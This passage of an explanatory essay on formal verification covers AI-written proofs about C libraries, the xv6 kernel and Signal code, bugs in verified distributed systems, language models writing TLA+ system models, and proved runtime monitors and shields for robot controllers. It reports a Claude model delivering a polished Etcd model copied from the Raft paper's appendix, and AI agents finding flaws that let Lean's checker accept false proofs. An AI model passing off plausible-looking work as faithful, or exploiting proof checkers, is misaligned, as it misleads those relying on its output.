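OpenNET says Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of a buffer. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years, which illustrates Dijkstra's complaint about testing.

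When Claude patches a library, the theorem is about the patched version, so users benefit only if the maintainers adopt the patch. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for the entry points that needed no code changes. It is also publishing the specifications for the entry points Claude could not prove, so other people can try.

### The code around the code

cJSON is a small library for reading JSON, a common text format for data. Its parser is 391 lines of C, and the proof about it has some 630,000 lines. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, against 23 for seL4.

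Most of this work can't be about the parser. A compiled program also contains start-up code, a memory allocator and functions for handling text and numbers, and a proof about the binary must cover every instruction that might run. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions. A parser of 391 lines might compile to 500 to 2,000 instructions, so if cJSON's binary is a similar size, around nine-tenths of it is code outside the parser.

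A program's surroundings are more complex on the machines people normally use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about an ordinary x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The Anthropic and Theorem binaries use a simpler library called musl. In musl, the function that compares two pieces of text compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with 4 jumps. The glibc version used on Leip's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and it runs before the program's own code starts.

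Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 began the project in mid-September 2026 and published the proof at the end of October. It covers the program from when Linux starts it until it exits. The proof assumes that the processor is the same model as the one in the team's test machine, that requests to Linux for memory never fail, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

The theorem also allows the program to crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, as long as it does nothing forbidden first. If it gets past start-up, it must end in one of the specified ways.

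### A kernel and its power supply

These library proofs all assume that Linux behaves as modelled. A proof about an operating-system kernel can't assume this, because the kernel manages the hardware itself. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching, on a much more detailed model of a computer. The model has eight processor cores that share memory, a disk that writes to memory by itself, and interrupts and power failures that can happen at any time.

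Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the formal model of the processor cores that RISC-V International, the organisation behind the instruction set, has adopted. They wrote their own models of memory, devices and power failures. They proved their theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can respond only by printing "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages, however the eight cores interleave their work. After a power failure, the files on the disk are still consistent.

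This theorem would also hold for a computer that never printed anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to show that it does print, but they haven't proved that it always will, or that one process can't leak data to another. The memory model is also stricter than the RISC-V standard, which lets a chip reorder a program's writes to memory, so the theorem doesn't cover chips that do this.

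AI agents wrote most of the proof, about 1.6 million lines, and the whole project took 102 days. It found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one bug in the official processor model. So work on a proof can sometimes reveal errors in the environment model. But it tends to reveal errors that make the proof harder, and an error that makes the kernel look safer than it is makes the proof easier.

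### The trusted base

If nobody reads the 1.6 million lines, we can trust them only as far as we trust the program that checks them. This checker is part of the trusted base, which is everything nobody has proved but that must be right for us to rely on a proof.

Proof checkers do have bugs, and some can let a checker accept a proof of something false. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that AI agents are very good at finding vulnerabilities in software, including the checker of the proof assistant Lean. Lean's developers published two reports on such problems in August 2026.

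Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, called con-leche, and proved it consistent under close supervision from Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so no one can use it to prove a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Lean's original checker verified the proof.

A compiler bug could still make con-leche accept a false proof. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now have to get past two programs built with different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

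The size of AI-written proofs is a new problem. con-leche can check the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds. But de Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running independent checkers won't scale that far.

Bugs in verified software seem to collect in the parts that nobody proved. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, found by feeding them random programs. CompCert had a few, but they were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. Testing that used six years of processor time found none in its verified middle. A post on the blog kirancodes.me describes the same pattern in lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean. One bug was in the header-reading code, which no theorem covered. The other was in Lean's runtime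 system, which every Lean program relies on.

A trusted base can also be large. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of code from the messaging app Signal, as compiled for ARM processors. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions. Someone has to make sure those 26,000 lines are right, and they are three times the length of seL4's C code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proofs cover a small one-to-one messaging program built to exercise Signal's library, not the whole library.

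### Which costs have fallen

Finding the proof has become dramatically cheaper.

| Program | What the proof establishes | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | the C code follows a full specification | 200,000 | about 20 person-years |
| xv6 | the compiled kernel keeps its invariants, and several commands print only what they should | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| 239 entry points in 123 libraries | no crash on any input under 64 MB | 180 million | a few weeks |

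The rows aren't strictly comparable, because seL4's theorem is in some ways the strongest and a line written by an AI about single instructions probably took less thought than a line from Klein's team. But xv6 is about three-quarters the size of seL4, and its paper has two authors. If both worked on nothing else for the 102 days, they spent a little over half a person-year.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected something like this and gave a good reason. It doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. Few other tasks give an AI such quick and reliable feedback.

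People still do some of the work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, which describes an earlier stage, reports that Claude could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications for xv6, and their instructions to the agents were three times as long as their paper.

Writing the environment model also takes less work than it used to, though the evidence for this is weaker. In 2012 Seshia reported that modeling a simple microcontroller took several months of mostly manual work. With help from AI, Zellic and V12 took about six weeks to write a model of x86 programs under Linux and the first proofs in it. They had a detailed manual and a real processor to compare the model with. Leip points out that a model of this kind has to be written only once, because every program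 for the same machine can use it.

Writing correct specifications remains difficult. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided the problem by using existing tests, but this meant that they proved something weak. People who write new specifications make many mistakes. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified code in Lean, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 problems. Its creators accepted every finding. For each of those problems, an AI could have produced a valid proof of the wrong property. The audit suggests that AI can help find such mistakes, but a person still had to confirm them.

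In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the projects above support their argument. When an AI also writes the model of the program, there is a further risk that the model doesn't match the code.

AI has done the least for adequacy. The evidence that a chip follows its manual still comes from testing chips, and Spectre went unnoticed for about two decades on some of the most heavily used machines in the world. This is tolerable for ordinary software because everyone who runs a program on a chip tests the same model a little, and a correction helps every proof that uses it. A model of one particular water tank doesn't benefit from this shared testing and correction.

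## Distributed systems on an unreliable network

Many services run on several computers so that they keep working when one breaks down. The computers send each other messages over a network, which is much less dependable than a processor. The usual environment model allows the network to lose, duplicate, or reorder messages, and to delay them for any length of time. It also allows any computer to crash at any moment.

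### A price on two servers

Suppose a shop's main server sends every price change to a backup server, which overwrites its copy of the price with whatever arrives. The specification is that the backup never returns to an older price. The main server sends two messages, first "10 euros" and then "12 euros". The number of histories a proof must cover depends on which faults the model allows. Each row of this table adds a fault to the row above.

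| What can happen | Possible histories at the backup |
|---|---|
| both messages arrive in order | 1 |
| they can arrive in the wrong order | 2 |
| the network can lose either or both | 5 |
| the network can deliver either one twice | 19 |
| the backup can crash and restart once | 90 |

With ten messages, reordering and loss alone allow 9,864,101 histories. If repeats or crashes are unlimited, even two messages allow infinitely many.

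The program is correct only in the first row. If the messages arrive in the wrong order, the price goes from 12 back to 10. To prevent this, the main server can number its messages, and the backup can ignore any message whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. This also handles repeats. Lost messages never make the price go back, but they can leave the backup out of date, so the main server has to resend each message until the backup acknowledges it. If an acknowledgement is lost, the main server resends a message the backup already has, so the backup will receive repeats even if the network never produces any. If the backup crashes, it loses the last number and may then accept an old message that arrives late. It therefore has to save the number and the price to disk together, and the proof has to assume that a crash can't interrupt the save halfway.

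The proof for the improved program is short, despite the number of histories. The disk always holds a price and number that the main server sent together, and no step lowers the number. Only three kinds of step matter: a message with a higher number arrives, some other message arrives, or the backup crashes. Each is easy to check, and together they cover every history, however long.

The environment model can also be short. *IronFleet*, a 2015 Microsoft Research project by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, models the network as a set of every message ever sent. The set never shrinks, and a server can receive any message in it at any time. This covers delays, reordering and repeats, and a lost message is one that no server ever receives. The model over-approximates real networks, since it allows a message to arrive ten years late, but this does little harm because programs can handle such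 behavior by numbering and resending their messages.

The model also allows the network to lose every message, so nobody can prove from it that the backup ever gets the new price. Such a proof needs a further assumption, such as that a message sent repeatedly eventually arrives. Computer scientists call a claim that something eventually happens a liveness property, and a claim that something bad never happens a safety property.

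### IronFleet and Verdi

The backup only has to copy what the main server sends. Keeping a service running when any server can crash, including the main one, is harder. A consensus protocol lets a group of servers build the same ordered list of requests even if some of them crash or lose contact. The best-known examples are Paxos and Raft, which both depend on majorities. Among five servers, any two groups of three share at least one member. So once a majority has accepted a request for some place in the list, every later majority includes a server with a record of it.

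Hawblitzel's team verified IronRSL, which uses Paxos to run the same program on several servers. Like the seL4 team, they used refinement with three layers. The top layer, described in only 85 lines, is a single computer that carries out requests one at a time. The middle layer is the protocol, with numbers of unlimited size and messages that need no encoding. The bottom layer is the code, which has to pack messages into bytes and avoid overflowing 64-bit numbers. The safety theorem is that clients only get answers the single computer could have given.

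The team also verified IronKV, which divides a table of data among several servers and moves parts of it between them. Its 34-line specification describes an ordinary table. If the network lost a message containing part of the table, that data would vanish, so the servers resend such messages until they receive an acknowledgement. The main invariant is that each entry belongs either to exactly one server or to one message in transit.

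The two systems have 5,114 lines of code and 39,253 lines of proof, or nearly 8 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. The tools probably explain part of the difference, because the team used Dafny, a language whose verifier fills in many small proof steps automatically. The project took 3.7 person-years, including developing the method, and both systems worked the first time the team ran them.

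Liveness took the most work to prove. For IronRSL's protocol, the proof that clients eventually get an answer is 7,869 lines long, while the proof that the answers are right is 3,379. The liveness proof also needs more assumptions about the environment. For instance, a majority of the servers must eventually keep running at some minimum speed, and messages between them must arrive within some maximum delay.

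People still have to read and trust about 1,400 lines. Only 119 of these describe what the two systems should do, and 591 describe the interface to the operating system and the network. Hawblitzel and colleagues also assumed that nobody tampers with messages, and that Windows, the compilers and the hardware work correctly. The proof treats each server's step as instantaneous, although the servers run at the same time. An informal argument, not checked by machine, justifies this provided that each server receives all of a step's messages before it sends any.

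*Verdi* (Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, 2015) deals with network faults separately from the program. Verdi is a framework for the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, that includes several network models with different faults. A programmer first proves a program correct on a reliable network. A verified transformer then converts it into a program that is correct on a less reliable network. In the price example, a transformer could add the message numbers, so the programmer would not have to think about repeated messages.

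Verdi's Raft is also a transformer, and it turns a program for one computer into one that runs on several and survives crashes. *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (Wilcox, Anton and colleagues, 2016) presented the first formal proof that Raft is safe. The proof needed 90 invariants, and proving one often meant changing others and repairing their proofs. The whole system is about 54,000 lines, nearly all of it proof, and doesn't include a proof of liveness.

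### Sixteen bugs, none in the protocols

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronRSL, Verdi's Raft and Chapar, a verified data store. One of them, Xi Wang, had worked on Verdi. They read the code, worked out what it assumed about its surroundings, and tested those assumptions. Their tools reordered and repeated packets, cut disk writes short, and returned false errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also looked for bugs known from unverified systems.

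| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| between the verified program and the operating system or network | 11 | a crash at the wrong moment destroys saved data |
| verification tools | 3 | the build tool reports success after the prover crashes |
| specifications | 2 | nothing forbids carrying out a request twice |
| the proved protocols | 0 | |

Most of the eleven were in the shim layer, the small amount of unverified code that connects the verified program to its surroundings. Of the eleven, five concerned communication, three the disk, and three limits on memory or message size. Verdi's shim layer, for example, deleted the old copy of the server's data before the new copy was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. The false assumption here is of the same kind as the one about the backup's disk in the price example.

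Another of the eleven bugs occurred in code generated from a verified program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof did not rule this out because its model of the machine has no memory limit.

### From a false assumption to a wrong answer

Chapar keeps copies of its data on several servers and guarantees causal consistency. For example, anyone who can see a reply can also see the request it answers. Fonseca and colleagues broke this guarantee with three clients, A, B and C, each using a different server.

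| Event | Request stored on C's server | Reply stored on C's server |
|---|---|---|
| A writes "NA" as the request | NA | none |
| A replaces it with "Request" | Request | none |
| B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" | Request | Reply |
| a second copy of A's first packet arrives | NA | Reply |

Client C now sees a reply to a request that doesn't seem to exist.

Each update sent between Chapar's servers listed the updates that had to precede it, and a server applied it only after applying all of those. A repeated packet could pass this check because the updates it depended on had already been applied. The algorithm was designed for a reliable network, where this check is enough, but Chapar's servers sent their updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, repeat and reorder packets. Losing a single packet could also stop the clients of one server from ever seeing later updates.

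Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that the theorem guarantees causal consistency if the network behaves as their model describes, but that guarantee doesn't help client C when the network behaves differently.

### Bad tools, weak specifications and the value of the proofs

The bugs in the tools and specifications didn't make the existing servers misbehave, but they could have let a faulty version pass verification. The prover packaged with IronFleet crashed because its libraries were the wrong kind, and the build tool reported the crash as a success. As a result, every program passed verification, including ones that asserted something plainly false.

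IronRSL's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once. The code did ensure this, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the code still passed verification. With the changed version, a customer whose payment request was resent after a lost reply might pay twice. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug, because they had a different understanding of what the specification was meant to guarantee. They added a comment to make the omission clear.

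The lack of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked, because Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for such bugs and consensus protocols are notoriously hard to implement. They also examined a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The unverified systems had far more features and users, so the bug counts can't be compared fairly, but the reports do show that experienced programmers make these mistakes.

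However, those 12 were only about 2% of the 555 bugs in the sample. About 70% were in data storage on single machines or in management tools, which the three verified systems mostly lacked. So proving the protocol correct removes some of the subtlest bugs, but most of a large system's bugs remain unless someone verifies the rest too.

Fonseca and colleagues recommend combining proofs with tests of the assumptions. Their test tools can automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The verified code doesn't need these tests, so the tools can target the much smaller interface around it.

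### Language models that reproduce the textbook

Chapar's proof did not protect its users because the environment model left out something the network does. An AI that writes such models could make the same kind of mistake. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2025) tested how well language models can write formal models of 11 real systems from their source code. The systems range from simple locks of about 200 lines to Etcd, a database in which other programs store important settings. Etcd is part of those programs' environment, so a model of Etcd can serve as part of their environment model.

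The language models write in TLA+, which describes a system by its variables and the steps that can change them. SysMoBench gives each TLA+ model four scores, for valid syntax, for how much of it a model checker can run without errors, for conformance to the code, and for the share of required invariants it satisfies. To measure conformance, the researchers record what the real system does and check whether the TLA+ model allows the same steps.

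In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks on the simplest lock. On Etcd's 2,159-line implementation of Raft, it was the only one of four language models to reach the conformance test, where it scored 8%, or 15% when it translated the code statement by statement.

*Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+*, a May 2026 article by the same team for SIGOPS, the ACM's operating-systems group, reports newer results. Leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax but averaged only about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants.

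According to the article, the team asked Claude for a model of Etcd's Raft and got one that had valid syntax, ran in the model checker and looked polished. But it was the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, and had very little to do with how Etcd works.

Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, had subtler errors. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each one keeps only the latest vote from every other server. The model also kept the old votes, so it could count votes that ZooKeeper would have discarded. When a real server receives a message from a later round of the election, it moves to that round and then processes the message, but a server in the model could never process it. With either error, the model excludes something that ZooKeeper does, so it is not an over-approximation, and a safety proof based on it might not apply to the real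 system.

The benchmark may even make the task look easier than it is. In a review also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), the blogger Murat Demirbas says the hardest skill in writing TLA+ is deciding what to leave out. But SysMoBench specifies which actions the AI should include and which details it should ignore, and provides templates for the invariants.

### Checking the model in both directions

Within months, *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results from a system in which AI agents write, test and repair a TLA+ model. With Claude Opus 4.8, Specula scored 100% on all four SysMoBench measures for five systems. The same language model without Specula's tools scored 70% for conformance.

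Specula's agents record the real system's behaviour and correct the model whenever it forbids something the system did. On its own, this check would encourage the agents to make the model too permissive. For example, a model that lets every server vote for any candidate can reproduce any recorded election, but it also allows elections that break the rules. Specula therefore also checks the model against invariants the protocol should satisfy. If the model violates one, the agents try to reproduce the violation in the real system to find out whether the error is in the model or the code.

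The agents needed these checks because they had to repair the model for each of the 48 systems they examined. They found 249 bugs, spending a median of $57 and less than four hours per system. The same researchers had previously spent months writing such models by hand. Specula's results don't prove that the systems are correct, since its searches usually cover only part of the behavior the model allows.

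AI can now write accurate models of some complicated software, if it can test them against the software itself. But the tests cover only behaviour that someone has recorded. In one SysMoBench run, the recordings never included a particular operation of a lock, so the conformance test couldn't evaluate that part of the model. Cheng and colleagues also say that Specula can't guarantee that its models include everything that matters.

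Fonseca and colleagues repeated packets on purpose, which is easy to do with software on a test network, and exposed Chapar's false assumption that the network never repeats a packet. Recordings of network traffic would not have revealed the error if they happened to contain no repeated packets.

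## A ground robot that must not hit obstacles

A model of a network can proceed in single steps, such as a message arriving or a server crashing. But a robot keeps moving between its program's decisions, so a proof about it has to cover the physics of driving as well as the program. The proof also needs some assumption about nearby people, carts and other robots.

*On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, 2013) proved that a robot using a well-known obstacle-avoidance method never drives into anything. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) extended the proofs to robots with a limited field of view and to more kinds of error.

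The robot uses the dynamic window algorithm, which Dieter Fox, Wolfram Burgard and Sebastian Thrun published in 1997. It takes the speeds and curves the robot could reach in the next moment and discards those that wouldn't let it stop before the nearest obstacle. Then it picks whichever of the rest best serves the robot's goal. The proofs leave out this last step because they show that every remaining option is safe, however the robot picks one.

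### The robot as a program

Mitsch and colleagues describe the robot and its surroundings together, as one program in differential dynamic logic, the logic whose relative completeness Platzer proved. Here is a simplified version for a robot driving straight at a wall, where x is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the acceleration:

    repeat any number of times:
        choose one of these:
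            a := −b                     (brake)
            if v = 0 then a := 0        (stay stopped)
            if x > D then a := A        (speed up)
        drive for at most e seconds:
            x' = −v,  v' = a,  while v ≥ 0

A prime marks a rate of change, so x' = −v means the distance shrinks at the robot's speed. The constants are the braking b, the acceleration A and the reaction time e, which is the longest the robot can go between decisions. We still have to find D, the distance beyond which speeding up is safe.

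The program doesn't specify which option the robot chooses, so the proof has to cover every choice. The theorem then applies to any controller that uses only these options.

For a program α and a condition P, the formula [α]P means that P is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one. The theorem about the wall is

(v = 0 and x > 0) → [robot] x > 0.

That is, a robot that starts at rest and away from the wall never reaches it. A run can end at any moment, so a condition that holds after every run holds throughout the drive. The program contains most of the assumptions about the world, including that the brakes deliver b and that the robot never takes longer than e to react.

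### How much distance is enough

As with the water tank, the specification, x > 0, is not an invariant. A robot one centimetre from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres a second satisfies x > 0 but cannot stop in time. The invariant has to ensure that the robot has room to stop. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2b), where b is the braking deceleration, so the invariant is x > v²/(2b).

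Call the difference between the two sides the margin. The proof has to show that none of the three options can use it up.

When the robot brakes, the distance to the wall shrinks at rate v. The stopping distance also shrinks at rate v, so the margin stays the same. When the robot is stopped, nothing changes. When it speeds up, every metre it drives costs a metre of distance and also adds A/b metres to the stopping distance, so the margin falls by A/b + 1. In e seconds the robot drives at most Ae²/2 + ev. It may therefore speed up only if

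x > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev).

The right-hand side is D, and Mitsch and colleagues use the same formula. A robot moving at 2 m/s needs about 1.31 metres if it brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds. If it accelerates until its next decision 0.1 seconds later, it travels 0.205 metres and reaches 2.1 m/s, then takes another 1.10 metres to stop.

The 1997 algorithm ignored the reaction time, so it required a distance of only v²/(2b), which is 1 metre here. A robot that left only this distance and continued at 2 m/s for a tenth of a second before braking would hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s. The mistake is easy to overlook when testing with a fast computer, but attempting a proof reveals it, because the case where the robot speeds up can't be proved.

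### Proving things about motion without solving the equations

The argument about the margin only required comparing rates of change, not working out where the robot is at a particular time. A condition that can be proved this way, by showing that the system cannot leave it while following the equations of motion, is called a differential invariant.

This is only a convenience for a robot moving in a straight line, because its equations are easy to solve. But real robots drive along curves, so the solutions contain sines and cosines, and arithmetic with these functions is undecidable. Mitsch and colleagues avoid them by representing the robot's direction as an arrow with two coordinates, c and s. If the robot turns at rate ω, the coordinates change at rates −ωs and ωc. The rate of change of c² + s² is then −2ωcs + 2ωcs = 0, so the arrow's length stays constant, and the proof needs no trigonometry.

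Another differential invariant is that the robot stays inside a square centred on its last position, with sides twice as long as the distance it has driven since then. This is true on any curve, so the proof doesn't depend on which curve the robot took. However, it makes the robot somewhat more cautious than necessary. If an obstacle is diagonally ahead, the robot may need up to √2 times the usual distance, or 1.85 metres instead of 1.31.

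Mitsch and colleagues did the proofs in KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X, two theorem provers for this logic. These provers break the program down piece by piece until only statements about adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers remain. An algorithm called quantifier elimination can determine whether any such statement is true, though in the worst case its running time grows doubly exponentially.

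### Obstacles that move

When obstacles can move, the papers assume only that none goes faster than some speed V. An obstacle may stop or reverse direction instantly, which no cart or person can do, so the model over-approximates the motion of nearly anything that stays within that speed.

The robot in the example needs up to 1.15 seconds to stop, counting its reaction time. An obstacle moving at 1 m/s can come 1.15 metres closer in that time, so the robot needs 2.46 metres instead of 1.31. In general, the condition becomes

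x > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + e(v + V)).

Even with this condition, the model allows an obstacle to drive into the robot after it has stopped in a corner, and no choice the robot makes once it is cornered will prevent this. Nobody can therefore prove that the robot is never in a collision. Mitsch and colleagues instead prove the weaker property that the robot is never in a collision while it is moving (if v ≠ 0, then x > 0), which roboticists call passive safety.

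Passive safety is worth having, even though the definition may seem too lenient, since a robot that stops a millimetre in front of a moving forklift counts as passively safe. Every collision involves at least one moving party, so if everything that moves is passively safe, nothing collides. If something that isn't passively safe hits the robot, the robot adds no speed of its own to the impact.

The papers also prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves obstacles enough room to stop. If obstacles react within half a second and can brake at 1 m/s², this adds another metre to the required distance, for a total of 3.46 metres. The theorem needs both kinds of formula because it says that every run of the robot leaves enough room and that at least one run of the obstacle stops in time. If an obstacle could stop but doesn't, it is to blame for the crash. The stronger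 guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly obstacles react and brake, which is harder to find out than their top speed.

A robot with sensors only at the front can't detect obstacles approaching from behind, so it can't be guaranteed to avoid them. For such robots, Mitsch and colleagues limit the guarantee to obstacles the robot could detect when it chose its curve, and require that the robot be able to stop within the area its sensors covered at that time. Formal rules for road traffic divide responsibility similarly.

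A robot that never moves satisfies all of these specifications, so the 2017 paper also proves that the robot can reach a waypoint and can cross an intersection. The intersection proof assumes that the obstacle stays above some minimum speed, since otherwise it could stop in the middle and stay there forever. As with the distributed systems, proving liveness took more work than proving safety. The person guiding the prover wrote 234 lines of instructions for the intersection, compared with 12 for passive safety.

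How cautious the robot has to be depends a lot on V, the assumed maximum speed of obstacles. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in a preprint of the same paper, calculated safe speeds for indoor robots. A robot that brakes and accelerates at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 seconds can pass a door frame 25 centimetres away at 0.61 m/s. If an obstacle beside the door might move at 1 m/s, the limit drops below 0.13 m/s, which would hold up people behind the robot. The robot can use a lower V when it can tell that everything nearby is slow, and this doesn't require a new proof.

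### The cost of inexact sensors and brakes

A real robot can measure its position and speed only approximately, and its wheels can slip. Mitsch and colleagues model each error as an interval. The measured position, for example, can be anywhere within a fixed distance of the true one, and the error can be in a different direction with each measurement. For slipping wheels, the worst case is when the robot speeds up on a dry floor and then has to brake on a wet one.

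This table shows the distance the example robot needs and the proof effort reported in the 2017 paper. Each of the last three rows adds one error to the moving-obstacle case.

| Environment model | Distance needed | Lines of instructions to the prover | Time to run the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| obstacles stand still | 1.31 m | 12 | 89 s |
| obstacles move at up to 1 m/s | 2.46 m | 12 | 268 s |
| moving obstacles, position wrong by up to 10 cm | 2.56 m | 12 | 485 s |
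| moving obstacles, motors and brakes lose up to a fifth of their force | 3.00 m | 21 | 299 s |
| moving obstacles, speed wrong by up to 0.1 m/s | 2.63 m | 12 | 404 s |

Accounting for position error increased the running time by 81%, though the number of proof steps rose by only 11%. Quantifier elimination took nearly all the time, and it slows down when there are more variables. Even the slowest of these proofs finished in about eight minutes on an ordinary computer. The formulas hold for every value of the constants, so someone who buys a better sensor can change a number without redoing the proof.

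These times don't include the hours people spent finding the model and the invariants. KeYmaera X expanded the 12 lines for passive safety into 51,956 steps, but the 12 lines contain most of the ideas.

An AI could probably supply such lines now. They are mostly guesses at differential invariants, plus a few simplifications, and the prover rejects wrong guesses, as with the library proofs. Trial and error works less well for writing the model. In 2025 Aditi Kabra and colleagues asked language models to translate undergraduate physics problems into a close relative of differential dynamic logic, and the language models succeeded on most but not all. Those problems had known answers to check against, which a new robot would not have.

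### A monitor derived from the proof

ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, produces a runtime monitor that checks whether the real robot is behaving as the model allows.

The monitor compares measurements from one moment with measurements from the next. The robot fits the model if at least one run of the model leads from the earlier values to the later ones. The formula for this condition is ⟨robot⟩(x = x⁺), where x stands for all the earlier values and x⁺ for the later ones.

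The robot can't check this by running the model, because the model contains open choices and differential equations and would be too slow. Instead, KeYmaera X applies the rules of the logic to the formula in advance until only arithmetic on the measured values is left, which the robot can evaluate quickly. Because each step is a proof step, nobody has to trust that a programmer translated the model correctly.

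For the robot and the wall, the part of the monitor that checks decisions is short. The new acceleration must be −b, or 0 with the robot stopped, or A with x > D. For moving obstacles, the monitor also checks that none is faster than V.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains why a measured state that passes the check is safe. Passing shows that the model can reach that state from a permitted start, and by the theorem, every such state is safe. If a check fails, the robot does something safe instead, such as braking.

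The monitor catches a bad decision before it does any harm. If the controller orders full acceleration 2 metres from a person, the monitor blocks the order before it reaches the motors. The monitor can also catch some errors in the model. Braking at 2 m/s² should reduce the speed by 0.2 m/s in a tenth of a second. If the speed drops by only half that, the measurements don't match any run of the model, and something is wrong with the brakes or the floor.

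However, an error in the model can be detected only after it has had some physical effect. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the monitor detects such violations at the earliest possible point, but that can still be too late. Suppose the example robot is driving at 2 m/s when a cyclist comes around a corner 2.5 metres away, heading straight for it at 5 m/s. The monitor detects that the cyclist is faster than V and the robot brakes at once, but they collide 0.38 seconds later, with the robot still moving at 1.2 m/s. The distance of 2.46 metres was right for obstacles moving at 1 m/s, and the proof does not cover the faster cyclist.

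Some errors stay hidden longer. Worn brakes don't show up in the measurements until the robot brakes. A glass door that the laser scanner doesn't register never shows up, because the monitor uses the same measurements as the controller.

A robot also needs a way to choose its response to an alarm. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vehicle that no longer slows down as quickly as it should. A monitor can detect this but can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier from now on, avoid dangerous roads or stop altogether. They also call for ways to tell whether a system has left the conditions it was designed for or whether the model describes those conditions wrongly. Either problem could make a ModelPlex check fail. Unlike an aircraft, a small indoor robot can usually just stop.

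### Simplex and shields

The idea of guarding an unverified controller with something simpler is older than ModelPlex. In the Simplex arrangement, which Danbing Seto and colleagues described in 1998, a system has a complicated, unverified controller that performs well and a simple controller that has been verified. A switch hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

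In this pattern, the ground robot's complicated controller might be a planner that weaves through a crowd, while the simple one only brakes, and the switch compares the distance with D. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that ModelPlex monitors, unlike the usual Simplex ones, come with a proof that they are correct and check the physics as well as the controller. A switch that checked only the controller's decisions would still be based on dry-floor braking when the floor was wet.

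Shields apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a reward. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced them for this purpose in 2018. A shield checks each action the learner proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. The learner then goes on choosing actions, whereas a Simplex system typically stays with its simple controller for a while. A shield can also work during training, which matters because a learner has to try many bad actions to find out that they are bad.

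Alshiekh's team computed their shields by treating the environment as an opponent in a game with finitely many states, so state explosion limits which problems the method can handle. In the same year, Nathan Fulton and Platzer instead used monitors derived from hybrid-system proofs. They proved that a learner restricted to actions the monitor allows stays safe during and after training, as long as the model is accurate.

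With this approach, the size of the learned controller doesn't affect the proof, because the theorem is about the options the monitor allows. The theorem would still take only its 12 lines if a neural network with a billion parameters drove the robot. This is probably the easiest way to get a guarantee about a controller nobody understands. But the monitor needs the distance to the obstacles, and if another neural network estimates this from camera images, the guarantee also depends on that network. The proofs can allow for a position that is off by 10 centimetres, but not for a person the network fails to detect.

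## Aircraft collision avoidance with lookup tables and neural networks

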